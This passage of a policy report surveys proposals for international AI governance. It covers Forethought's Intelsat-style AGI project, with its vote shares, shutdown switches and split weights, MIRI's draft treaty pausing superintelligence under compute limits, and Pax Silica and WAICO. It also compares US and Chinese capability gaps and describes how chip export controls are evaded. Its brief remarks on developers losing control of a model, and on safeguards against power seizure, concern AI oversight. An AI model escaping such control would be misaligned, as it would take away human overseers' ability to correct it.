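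The signatories did not say who would decide to slow down, by how much, or what would happen to a country that refused, and they did not discuss how to share AI's benefits. Being vague helped them win support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they disagree among themselves. Comments that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* show how widely. One OpenAI researcher wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who also signed opposed stopping at all.

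OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. But by a rough count that Mowshowitz cites, only about 4% of the employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, and half of those who did worked at Anthropic.

Nate Soares of MIRI thought the statement far too soft. If engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapsing, he wrote, someone would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the things the signatories wanted time for, would help at all once AI was improving itself. Other critics saw the statement as the first step towards an international tyranny. Mowshowitz replies that if governments prepare nothing, they will either fail to coordinate in a crisis or coordinate by much worse means. This is a good reason to prepare, though it does not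 settle who should be able to use the tools.

In September, the American state lawmakers who sponsored three AI safety laws wrote a letter calling on the companies to coordinate their pace among themselves, without waiting for tools or treaties (New York State Assembly, 2026). The companies would make the decisions and could act quickly if competition law allowed it, but they could not bind a developer in another country.

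### Building it together

A joint project would require a greater commitment from governments, because they would develop advanced AI together and give up doing so separately. Supporters often cite CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European states founded in the 1950s. Each member has one vote on CERN's council, richer members pay more, and the laboratory publishes its results. But physicists at CERN do not make a product that companies and armies compete to own, and if a joint laboratory published everything it learned about advanced AI, the people its members most wanted to exclude could learn from it too.

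Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes a different precedent in Intelsat, an international body that built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might manage the arrival of advanced AI. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at nearly all economically relevant mental work.

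The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone. It was well ahead in the technology, and the telephone company AT&T was already planning its own system. But AT&T's system would have served mainly rich countries, and the US government wanted to win over poor ones before the Soviet Union did. In 1964 it signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested money and in exchange received a financial return, use of the satellites and free access to the inventions. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

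Votes depended on each country's expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. The rules ensured that its share could never fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. But for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5% of the votes, which it could not reach without some European votes. The requirement fell to 8.5% for a few of these decisions if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them indefinitely.

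The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. Permanent agreements in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had traded later influence, which it expected to lose anyway, for control over the first decisions. With AI, such a bargain would be harder to trust, since the country that controls the first decisions might gain enough power to ignore the later ones. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could hold a member to its promises once it had a decisive strategic advantage.

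Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and would ban the largest training runs outside the project unless it approved them. The limit would be 10²⁷ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of which training consists. Forethought would divide the ownership as follows:

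- the United States would hold 52%;
- the other eight founders would hold 15% between them;
- all countries in good standing would receive 10%, half of it in equal parts and half according to population;
- other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would have no votes.

The United States could decide most matters by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to train into it, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need nearly all the other founders' votes, or some from later members. But if companies bought the whole 23% as non-voting shares, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would have 68% of the votes. It would then need only the agreement of two-thirds of the founders to make a major decision.

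A country is in good standing if it has not attacked members or trained a model above the limit without permission. It could trade in AI products and would get cheap access to some of the project's models, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. Its share of the profits would be small. If 190 countries qualified, one with a hundredth of the world's population would own about 0.08% of the project. By Drexler's reasoning, a poor country might accept that if the profits were enormous. Only members, however, could influence decisions or buy the most advanced chips. The project would exclude countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade.

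The obvious danger is that one project, largely under one government, would hold more power than any company or country does now. Forethought lists this among its main doubts and suggests several safeguards. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have a switch that could shut the data centres down. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, which nobody could use unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These safeguards are better than trusting one government's good intentions, but the switches would help only if foreign leaders recognised a seizure of power and used them before American engineers could disconnect them.

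Sharing the work among nine governments would also give spies more targets. In an online discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, one reader thought that it would be hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone might be reason enough to reject one. Forethought agrees that having more participants would make secrets harder to protect than they would be in a purely American project, but it expects security to be better than at private companies.

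China could join as an ordinary member but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not accept it as one. Taiwan would not be a founder either, to make it easier for China to join. Beijing, which has backed a body of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), might see little difference between this project and Amodei's coalition. Forethought acknowledges that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It also wants the project to pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, to give the allies who share control a large enough lead over everyone else to pause at dangerous moments. A project under the United Nations would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but Forethought thinks it less feasible, partly because the Security Council could deadlock over it.

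### Agreeing to stop

MIRI's technical governance team does not want a joint project yet, mainly because an international team might be no better than an American one at controlling what it built. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which countries would stop advancing AI until they could do so safely, possibly for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), also proposed a moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

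MIRI's draft limits how much computation a training run can use, because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only listed methods, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles |
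| More than 10²³, as further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computation as MIRI would permit. Forethought would require the project's approval only for runs a thousand times larger than 10²⁴ operations.

Limits on training also require limits on hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspectors. A developer at that limit would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. By comparison, the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 is about 750 H100s.

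The treaty would also ban some research. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep the limits effective.

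The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. Both would have to consent to any new policy, and each could veto the decisions of the technical staff. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the two could change the treaty without them. The council might admit more members later. The draft lets either power block the council from acting against it, whereas the Baruch Plan of 1946 for atomic energy would have allowed no country to veto its own punishment. The two countries may not sign without this veto, but it means that the council could discipline a country such as Brazil more easily than it could discipline China or the United States.

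In return, members could keep using today's models and buy chips for permitted purposes. Countries would mainly share protection from a disaster, along with the decision about when to continue. The draft does not redistribute AI's profits.

Many people would think a halt sacrifices too much. Scher and colleagues accept that it would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The exceptions for medicine would save some of the benefits that Amodei hopes for, but probably not those that depend on a very capable general model. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but want to be ready for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. A government that puts the chance of human extinction at 10% might agree with them, but one that puts it at 0.1% and expects AI to cure common cancers within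 a decade would have good reason to refuse.

The treaty could also help a dictator, because it would concentrate AI chips in a limited number of places, monitor their use, and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be far worse. This is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is distant or impossible, little would justify the surveillance.

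Events since November 2025 have made the draft harder to apply. Scher and colleagues warned that countries had to stop before anyone trained a dangerous model, such as one that can substantially automate AI research, because afterwards they would also have to control how people used it. If current models are already speeding up AI research as much as Amodei believes, limits on new training may no longer be enough, and inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models are doing.

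### Enforcement by force

A country could not simply decline to take part. MIRI's draft starts with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If these failed and there was credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, any member could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A member could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, and it could still face an attack afterwards.

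This resembles MAIM, but the attacker would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. It could not take territory or overthrow a government, and the council would review what it had done. Members would also have agreed in advance on what was forbidden, which would remove some of the uncertainty about red lines. But a single state could still attack based on its own reading of the evidence. If the suspect were Russia, which has thousands of nuclear warheads, the treaty would not make an attack any less dangerous.

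Scher and colleagues expect that force would rarely be necessary, because a coalition led by the United States and China could attract or pressure almost everyone else. They also admit that neither government is worried enough to sign, and the Trump administration rejects global rules on AI. They therefore suggest building up to the treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building measures.

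### Why treaties also need export controls

Both detailed plans would deny chips to countries that stay outside. Under MIRI's draft, members would by default refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines for making them, as American officials did with chips for China until January 2026. Members would need special permission even to sell non-members other advanced chips. Forethought would reserve the most advanced chips for members of its project.

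A limit on AI fails if someone outside it can keep developing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Refusing to sell chips to countries outside the agreement makes catching up much harder, without attacking anyone. It also gives countries a reason to join, since members can own chips without fear of sanctions or sabotage.

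The precedents come from both a cooperative and a divided world. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which almost every state has joined, restricts exports of nuclear material and equipment. Scher and colleagues also cite the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which Western countries kept technology, including semiconductors, from the Communist bloc during the Cold War. They would let non-members rent chips in members' data centres under supervision, but they mention a ban on renting as a possible next step, and the American rule of November 2026 already imposes part of such a ban.

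The same customs officers, chip registers and lists of forbidden buyers could therefore serve either a bloc or a treaty. Scher and colleagues want governments to take steps now, including tracking AI chips, keeping chip production in a small group of countries, and setting up hotlines between Washington and Beijing.

The two proposals differ in who makes the rules and how a country can escape them. Amodei's coalition would also be open to newcomers, but democracies would write its standards first, while MIRI would give China a veto from the start. China would have to accept limits on its own AI in return, and the United States would have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

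## Two new groupings of states: Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have so far founded much looser groupings than Amodei's coalition or MIRI's treaty, neither of which exists. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on AI supply chains. In July 2026 China and 28 other states signed an agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which promises to spread AI to developing countries. So far neither grouping obliges its members to share technology with each other or to withhold it from outsiders, though commentators often present the two as rival camps.

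### Pax Silica

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), by the Washington think tank ITIF, describes Pax Silica as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic security. It covers most of what AI physically depends on, from minerals and energy to chip factories and data centres.

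The United States presents Pax Silica as a defence against coercion. In a statement quoted by LatestLY, the State Department says the initiative aims to reduce "coercive dependencies", protect the materials and capabilities that AI needs, and ensure that "aligned nations" can develop and use AI at scale. The department calls it a "positive-sum partnership" and denies wanting to isolate anyone. The worry about coercion has some basis, since China has already used its control of minerals against the United States. Countries that can replace each other's lost supplies are harder to threaten in this way. Geography also makes supplies vulnerable. According to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, the war in Iran stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026.

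Washington has chosen members mainly for what they can contribute, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Japan and South Korea make chips, Australia has minerals, India has engineers, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have energy and money to invest. Amodei's coalition would instead start with democracies. Qatar and the Emirates, both monarchies, became the eighth and ninth signatories of Pax Silica within weeks of its launch (Hudson Institute, 2026).

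India joined Pax Silica on 20 February 2026. At the ceremony the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, called it "the coalition that will define the 21st century economic and technological order" (Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026)). The Philippines was also a member by the second summit, held in Washington on 25 June. That day the European Commission announced it had signed for the European Union. It said it wanted secure chip supplies, better coordination with trusted partners and new business for European firms (European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026)). The National also lists the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, as a member by then. The Dutch had earlier declined to sign despite repeated American requests, the Atlantic Council reports.

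At the June summit, 35 countries also signed a separate text, the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. The signatories also agreed to widen access to compute, ease the flow of venture capital between their countries, and explore jointly exporting complete packages of AI technology, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who designed Pax Silica, told the summit that governments should see AI "through the lens of opportunity" and not mainly as something to restrict. At least ten governments signed the statement but not the declaration on supply chains. The difference between the two texts matters for the EU, which has one of the world's strictest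 AI laws. The Commission's notice mentions only the declaration.

Published membership counts vary because some writers mix the two texts or include governments that take part without signing. ITIF counted 25 signatories of the declaration in August 2026. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* gives 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which matches ITIF's count if Taiwan is left out. The Atlantic Council describes Taiwan as a partner that has not signed. Taiwan's absence from the signatories is awkward for a supply chain coalition because TSMC's factories there make the most important AI chips.

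Sceptics think the real aim of Pax Silica is to contain China. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that one aim is to reduce global dependence on China, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes the initiative as setting a political and material perimeter. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market in two. But the declaration is non-binding, so no signatory has to copy the American chip controls, and the Trump administration is itself divided over how hostile to China the initiative should be. The controls that deny China technology are older than Pax Silica and would continue without it.

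Others complain that Pax Silica does too little. Bean reports criticism that it is unfocused, centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. The Atlantic Council points out that members still need minerals from countries outside the group. It adds that members get "concierge" help with buying American AI products, but foreign companies appear ineligible to join the American consortia that export them. So far, Pax Silica looks more like a network of customers and suppliers around the United States than an alliance whose members develop AI together.

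### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes the agreement article by article. WAICO has four purposes: to develop AI that puts people first and is available to all, to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for AI, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to address AI's risks together. It covers only civilian AI. In practice, it would match countries that need AI products with countries that can supply them, help train people, coordinate technical standards, and support open-source development.

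WAICO's council makes decisions and its secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members must be present for the council to meet. It tries to reach consensus, but if it can't, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With 38 members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and if all 26 voted, 18 could carry a decision. Magliveras describes no Chinese veto and no extra votes for China, so China has much less formal control than the United States would have with its 52% in Forethought's proposed AGI project. But China has informal advantages, since the headquarters are in Shanghai and many members may depend on Chinese technology. Companies and individuals can also give money if the council agrees and the gift does not distort WAICO's aims, so Chinese AI developers could become important donors.

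Magliveras thinks WAICO could eventually adopt legally binding principles on AI without a new treaty. That would be a considerable step for an organisation whose listed functions are to coordinate, promote and share. WAICO has no inspectors, and its members have accepted no limit on the AI they build. Their clearest obligation is to pay annual contributions, which are based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. A country that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice.

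Chinese official notices list 37 signatories to the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the first 29. *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a ministry notice republished by Fudan University, lists eight more that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* reported 38 about a month after the founding.

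Signing the agreement does not make it binding, and only three countries have to ratify it before it takes effect. Magliveras warns that WAICO could therefore start work with very few full members. The Russian government accepted the agreement in November. Klerk.ru's Russian report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* also counts 38 signatories and gives 26 November 2026 as the date the agreement takes effect, though that may only be when the Russian decree took effect.

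A Chinese estimate gives the 37 publicly named countries nearly half the world's land and population, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The population share seems high, since ordinary figures give about 40%. Few of these countries apart from China have much AI technology to share.

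### China's vision of shared AI

Xi Jinping presented WAICO on 17 July as an answer to the wishes of the Global South, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. He said AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" and not "a solo performance by a single country", as quoted by IAPP. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes WAICO in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) as part of an effort to make AI an international public good that benefits everyone.

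Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Open-weight models come close because anyone can copy them, and Chinese open-weight models have made the country's AI very widely available. The Next Web reports that Alibaba's Qwen models passed three billion downloads in six months, while Google's Gemma had 418 million and Meta's Llama 227 million across 2026. Downloads are a rough measure because software often fetches the same model many times, but the difference is large.

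Compute, however, is not a public good, because a chip that is busy with one country's work is unavailable to others. A government that downloads Qwen for free must still buy or rent the chips to run it, and China is itself short of advanced chips. According to state media, China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, which would help them use AI but would not give them data centres. Chinese developers can also stop publishing new models at any time.

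The other main idea in China's vision is sovereignty. In a July 2026 position paper, the government argued that each country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology. This argument appeals to countries that dislike foreign conditions on aid or trade. It also makes collective limits harder to justify, because a country with an unqualified right to choose its path could choose to build something dangerous. A government can still consent to limits, as it does when it signs a treaty, but WAICO does not ask governments to do so.

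European sceptics focus on who would write the rules. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, warns that WAICO could normalise Beijing's alternative to human-rights-based AI governance, although it considers China's bid for leadership more aspirational than effective so far. SESEC compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones.

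WAICO also operates outside the UN system, as Caixin Global (2026) points out, although its agreement calls for convergence with UN work on AI. Despite these criticisms, a country with few engineers may gain more from Chinese training and free models than it loses by adopting a Chinese technical standard. But it may find switching later expensive, which is the same kind of dependence that Lutnick hoped American chips would create in China.

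### Whether these are two blocs

| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | 7 founders; 25 signatories by August 2026 | 29 first signatories; 38 about a month later |
| **Purpose** | Secure supply chains for AI, free of coercion | Wider access to AI and joint governance of civilian AI |
| **Obligations** | None that are legally binding | Annual contributions and a year's notice before leaving; no limits on AI development |
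| **Severe AI risk** | Helberg speaks of attacks on infrastructure and networks; the separate AI statement favours growth over strict regulation | A general promise to address AI risks together |

Kazakhstan is on both lists. It signed the WAICO agreement on the first day and is one of the 21 Pax Silica members that The National names. None of the other 20 is among WAICO's 37 named signatories. Pax Silica members that The National does not name could add to the overlap, but it is probably small.

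The division does not simply follow older alliances. Magliveras mentions a suggestion that WAICO grew out of BRICS, the group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. But India and the Emirates, both BRICS members, chose Pax Silica. Serbia and Georgia, both candidates to join the EU, signed with China.

Neither grouping has done much about the dangers discussed in earlier sections. WAICO's promise to address AI risks is too general for developers to use in deciding when to stop, and it excludes military AI, which includes the weapons that rivals fear most. At the Pax Silica summit, Helberg said that his government managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that its partners would not come under attack. That approach addresses misuse of a finished model, but it would not help if developers lost control of a model before its release.

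Both groupings also offer members AI products but little say over how companies make them. A Pax Silica member can get help buying American AI, and a WAICO member can get help using Chinese AI, but neither gains a vote on which systems the leading developers build or how fast they build them.

National laws still divide states more than these two groupings do. The American chip rule of November 2026, for example, does not closely follow the membership of either group. Its new licence requirement for chip shipments covers Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, as well as Indonesia, Malaysia and Brazil, which signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. Singapore had faced similar treatment in the second tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, along with India and the Emirates. The Atlantic Council reports that they objected to the idea that Washington had to keep them at least a generation behind the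 frontier.

### The choices open to middle powers

Countries such as Brazil, India, Germany and Indonesia are often called middle powers. They are too large for Washington or Beijing to ignore but cannot match either in AI. Capri (2026) estimates in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* that the United States and China together accounted for more than 70% of global AI investment and 80% of breakthrough research in 2025.

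A middle power can align with one side. If it has something the other members need, it may be able to bargain over the terms, as the Netherlands was well placed to do before it joined Pax Silica. A country without such an asset has less to bargain with, and joining does not guarantee it access to American AI. The June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models made no exception for Pax Silica members.

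Joining both groupings is attractive because membership involves few binding commitments. Kazakhstan was in the American group when its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership in Shanghai three weeks after the Washington summit. A country in this position can compare offers and turn to the other side if one supplier cuts it off. The Next Web reports that the State Department drafted a letter to discourage this, warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement against "duplicative initiatives" and adding that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The letter did not mention China or WAICO, and the department had not sent it when the report appeared. If Washington forced a choice, the two groupings would look much more like blocs, but some governments might choose China, especially those that want cheap models more than the newest chips.

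Capri wants middle powers to build institutions for AI safety. European countries, Canada, Australia and Japan would develop shared tests and common rules, deal directly with American AI companies, and join as many safety groups as they could while trying to involve both Washington and Beijing. His model for pooling money and facilities is CERN. Such institutions could check products before they are sold in member countries and give governments an independent opinion of new models, but they could not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous one. The Netherlands and Japan could, however, refuse to supply equipment if they were willing to offend both powers.

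These countries have also been slow to agree. Capri cites the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention as the first legally binding treaty in the field, but Magliveras found in August 2026 that fewer than half of the eligible states had signed it and none had ratified it.

### The United Nations as a third venue

The UN has one advantage over both groupings in that its members include the United States and China. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's preliminary report appeared that month. Its Russian version, *Предварительный доклад Независимой международной научной группы по искусственному интеллекту* (2026), promises an evidence-based assessment without undue optimism or pessimism. A shared account of the evidence would help governments that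 distrust American or Chinese companies' claims about their own models.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the WAICO signing and spoke at the conference the next day. According to Xinhua, he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi announced in 2023. His remark helped China present the organisation as a supplement to the UN. But he also said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". That principle counts against any body led by one power, whether the United States or China.

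Magliveras is sharply critical of the UN's own efforts. He sees no prospect that they will produce binding rules, and no discussion of a treaty. He expects other organisations to take over this work, and thinks that if WAICO wrote workable rules first, the UN could hardly ignore them. WAICO's members would first have to agree on those rules, and the United States could still reject them at the UN. For now, the UN lets rivals and middle powers discuss AI together, but it cannot require any of them to slow AI development or share anything.

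## Do controls preserve a lead, and is the lead used for safety?

No international body can yet make a developer slow down, so any extra time for safety has to come from the leading country's head start. Those who want one bloc to lead make two factual claims, that export controls keep China behind and that the leader will use the time to make AI safer. Controls could keep China behind even if the leader doesn't use the time for safety.

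### How far behind China's models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, in fields from cybersecurity to mathematics. It used the scores to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, a method borrowed from research on exams. By this estimate, DeepSeek's model was as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of only two months.

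The choice of tests explains much of the difference:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2, non-public tasks (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench, non-public (translating programs between languages) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models get nearly everything right on the first two tests, so those tests can show only a small gap. The other two are harder and use tasks developers have not seen, which they cannot easily train for. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls, but it settled its list of tests before it saw the results.

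Reports that China has nearly caught up usually rely on percentages. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the two countries' best models 2.7% apart. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3% in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Bloomberg Intelligence compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek's best model had 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Such figures are hard to convert into time, because a developer might close a two-point gap in a few weeks on one test but need a year on another.

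The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, provides a longer record. Epoch AI, the research organisation that compiles it, finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months up to December 2025, with a gap that varied between 4 and 14 months.

In May 2026 Epoch AI also estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private, by four months. This is not a measure of China's distance from the United States, though people often quote it as one, because OpenAI and Google have published open-weight models too and the Chinese company Alibaba keeps some of its models closed. The two gaps were similar in the spring of 2026 because Chinese companies published some of their strongest models. Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, for instance, scored slightly higher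 on the index than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, the gap between open and closed models would grow even if China had not fallen further behind the United States.

The four-month estimate also depends on a lenient test. For each day from January to late May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It recalculated the scores many times from resampled data, and the open model counted as matching the leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the gap would have been six months. Epoch finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the average score difference of 8 points represents about seven months of progress.

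Even that estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and developers of closed models do not always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI's British counterpart, looked only at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost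 seven months older. The institute has fewer of these simulations and treats them as weaker evidence. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

Moonshot released a stronger model, Kimi K3, that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so about 20 times. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

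Developers release models only every few months, so any estimate of the gap in months also depends on how one fills in the time between releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the US and Chinese results, as CAISI does. A fair estimate of the gap for most of 2026 is six to eight months, though it may have grown since. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and American efforts to stop the copying of models.

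Chinese models are still useful despite a lag of this size. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A model that matches last winter's best may be good enough for ordinary business. The safety argument, however, is about who first builds a dangerous system.

### How much compute China has, and how it gets it

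The gap in compute is much wider than the gap in models. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented capacity. That is roughly an eighth of the world's total.

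80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on large global problems, says in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the United States has about 16 times as much compute as China. This is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk's figures. American cloud companies hold about 16 million H100-equivalents, less than six times ChinaTalk's total for China. Part of the difference may come from chips that Chinese companies rent from American ones, which analysts can count towards either country.

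Smuggling is the best-known way around the controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network, broken up by American prosecutors, that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Trade records suggest a larger flow. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China across all routes by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a quarter of ChinaTalk's total for China, and the highest is more than half.

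Renting is legal in many cases and probably supplies more compute. 80,000 Hours describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how common this is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the total between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets this trade but is too recent to have had a visible effect.

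Chinese companies also buy what the rules allow. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, and used them for AI.

Enforcement can still limit these leaks. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Some of that trade may have moved to other countries, and some of the chips may have stayed in Malaysia for Chinese companies to rent. Gomes argues that restrictions push activity into places where nobody can watch it. He is writing mainly about limits on models, but the argument also applies to hardware, because a regulator knows less about a smuggled chip than about one sold under licence.

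### Copying from American models

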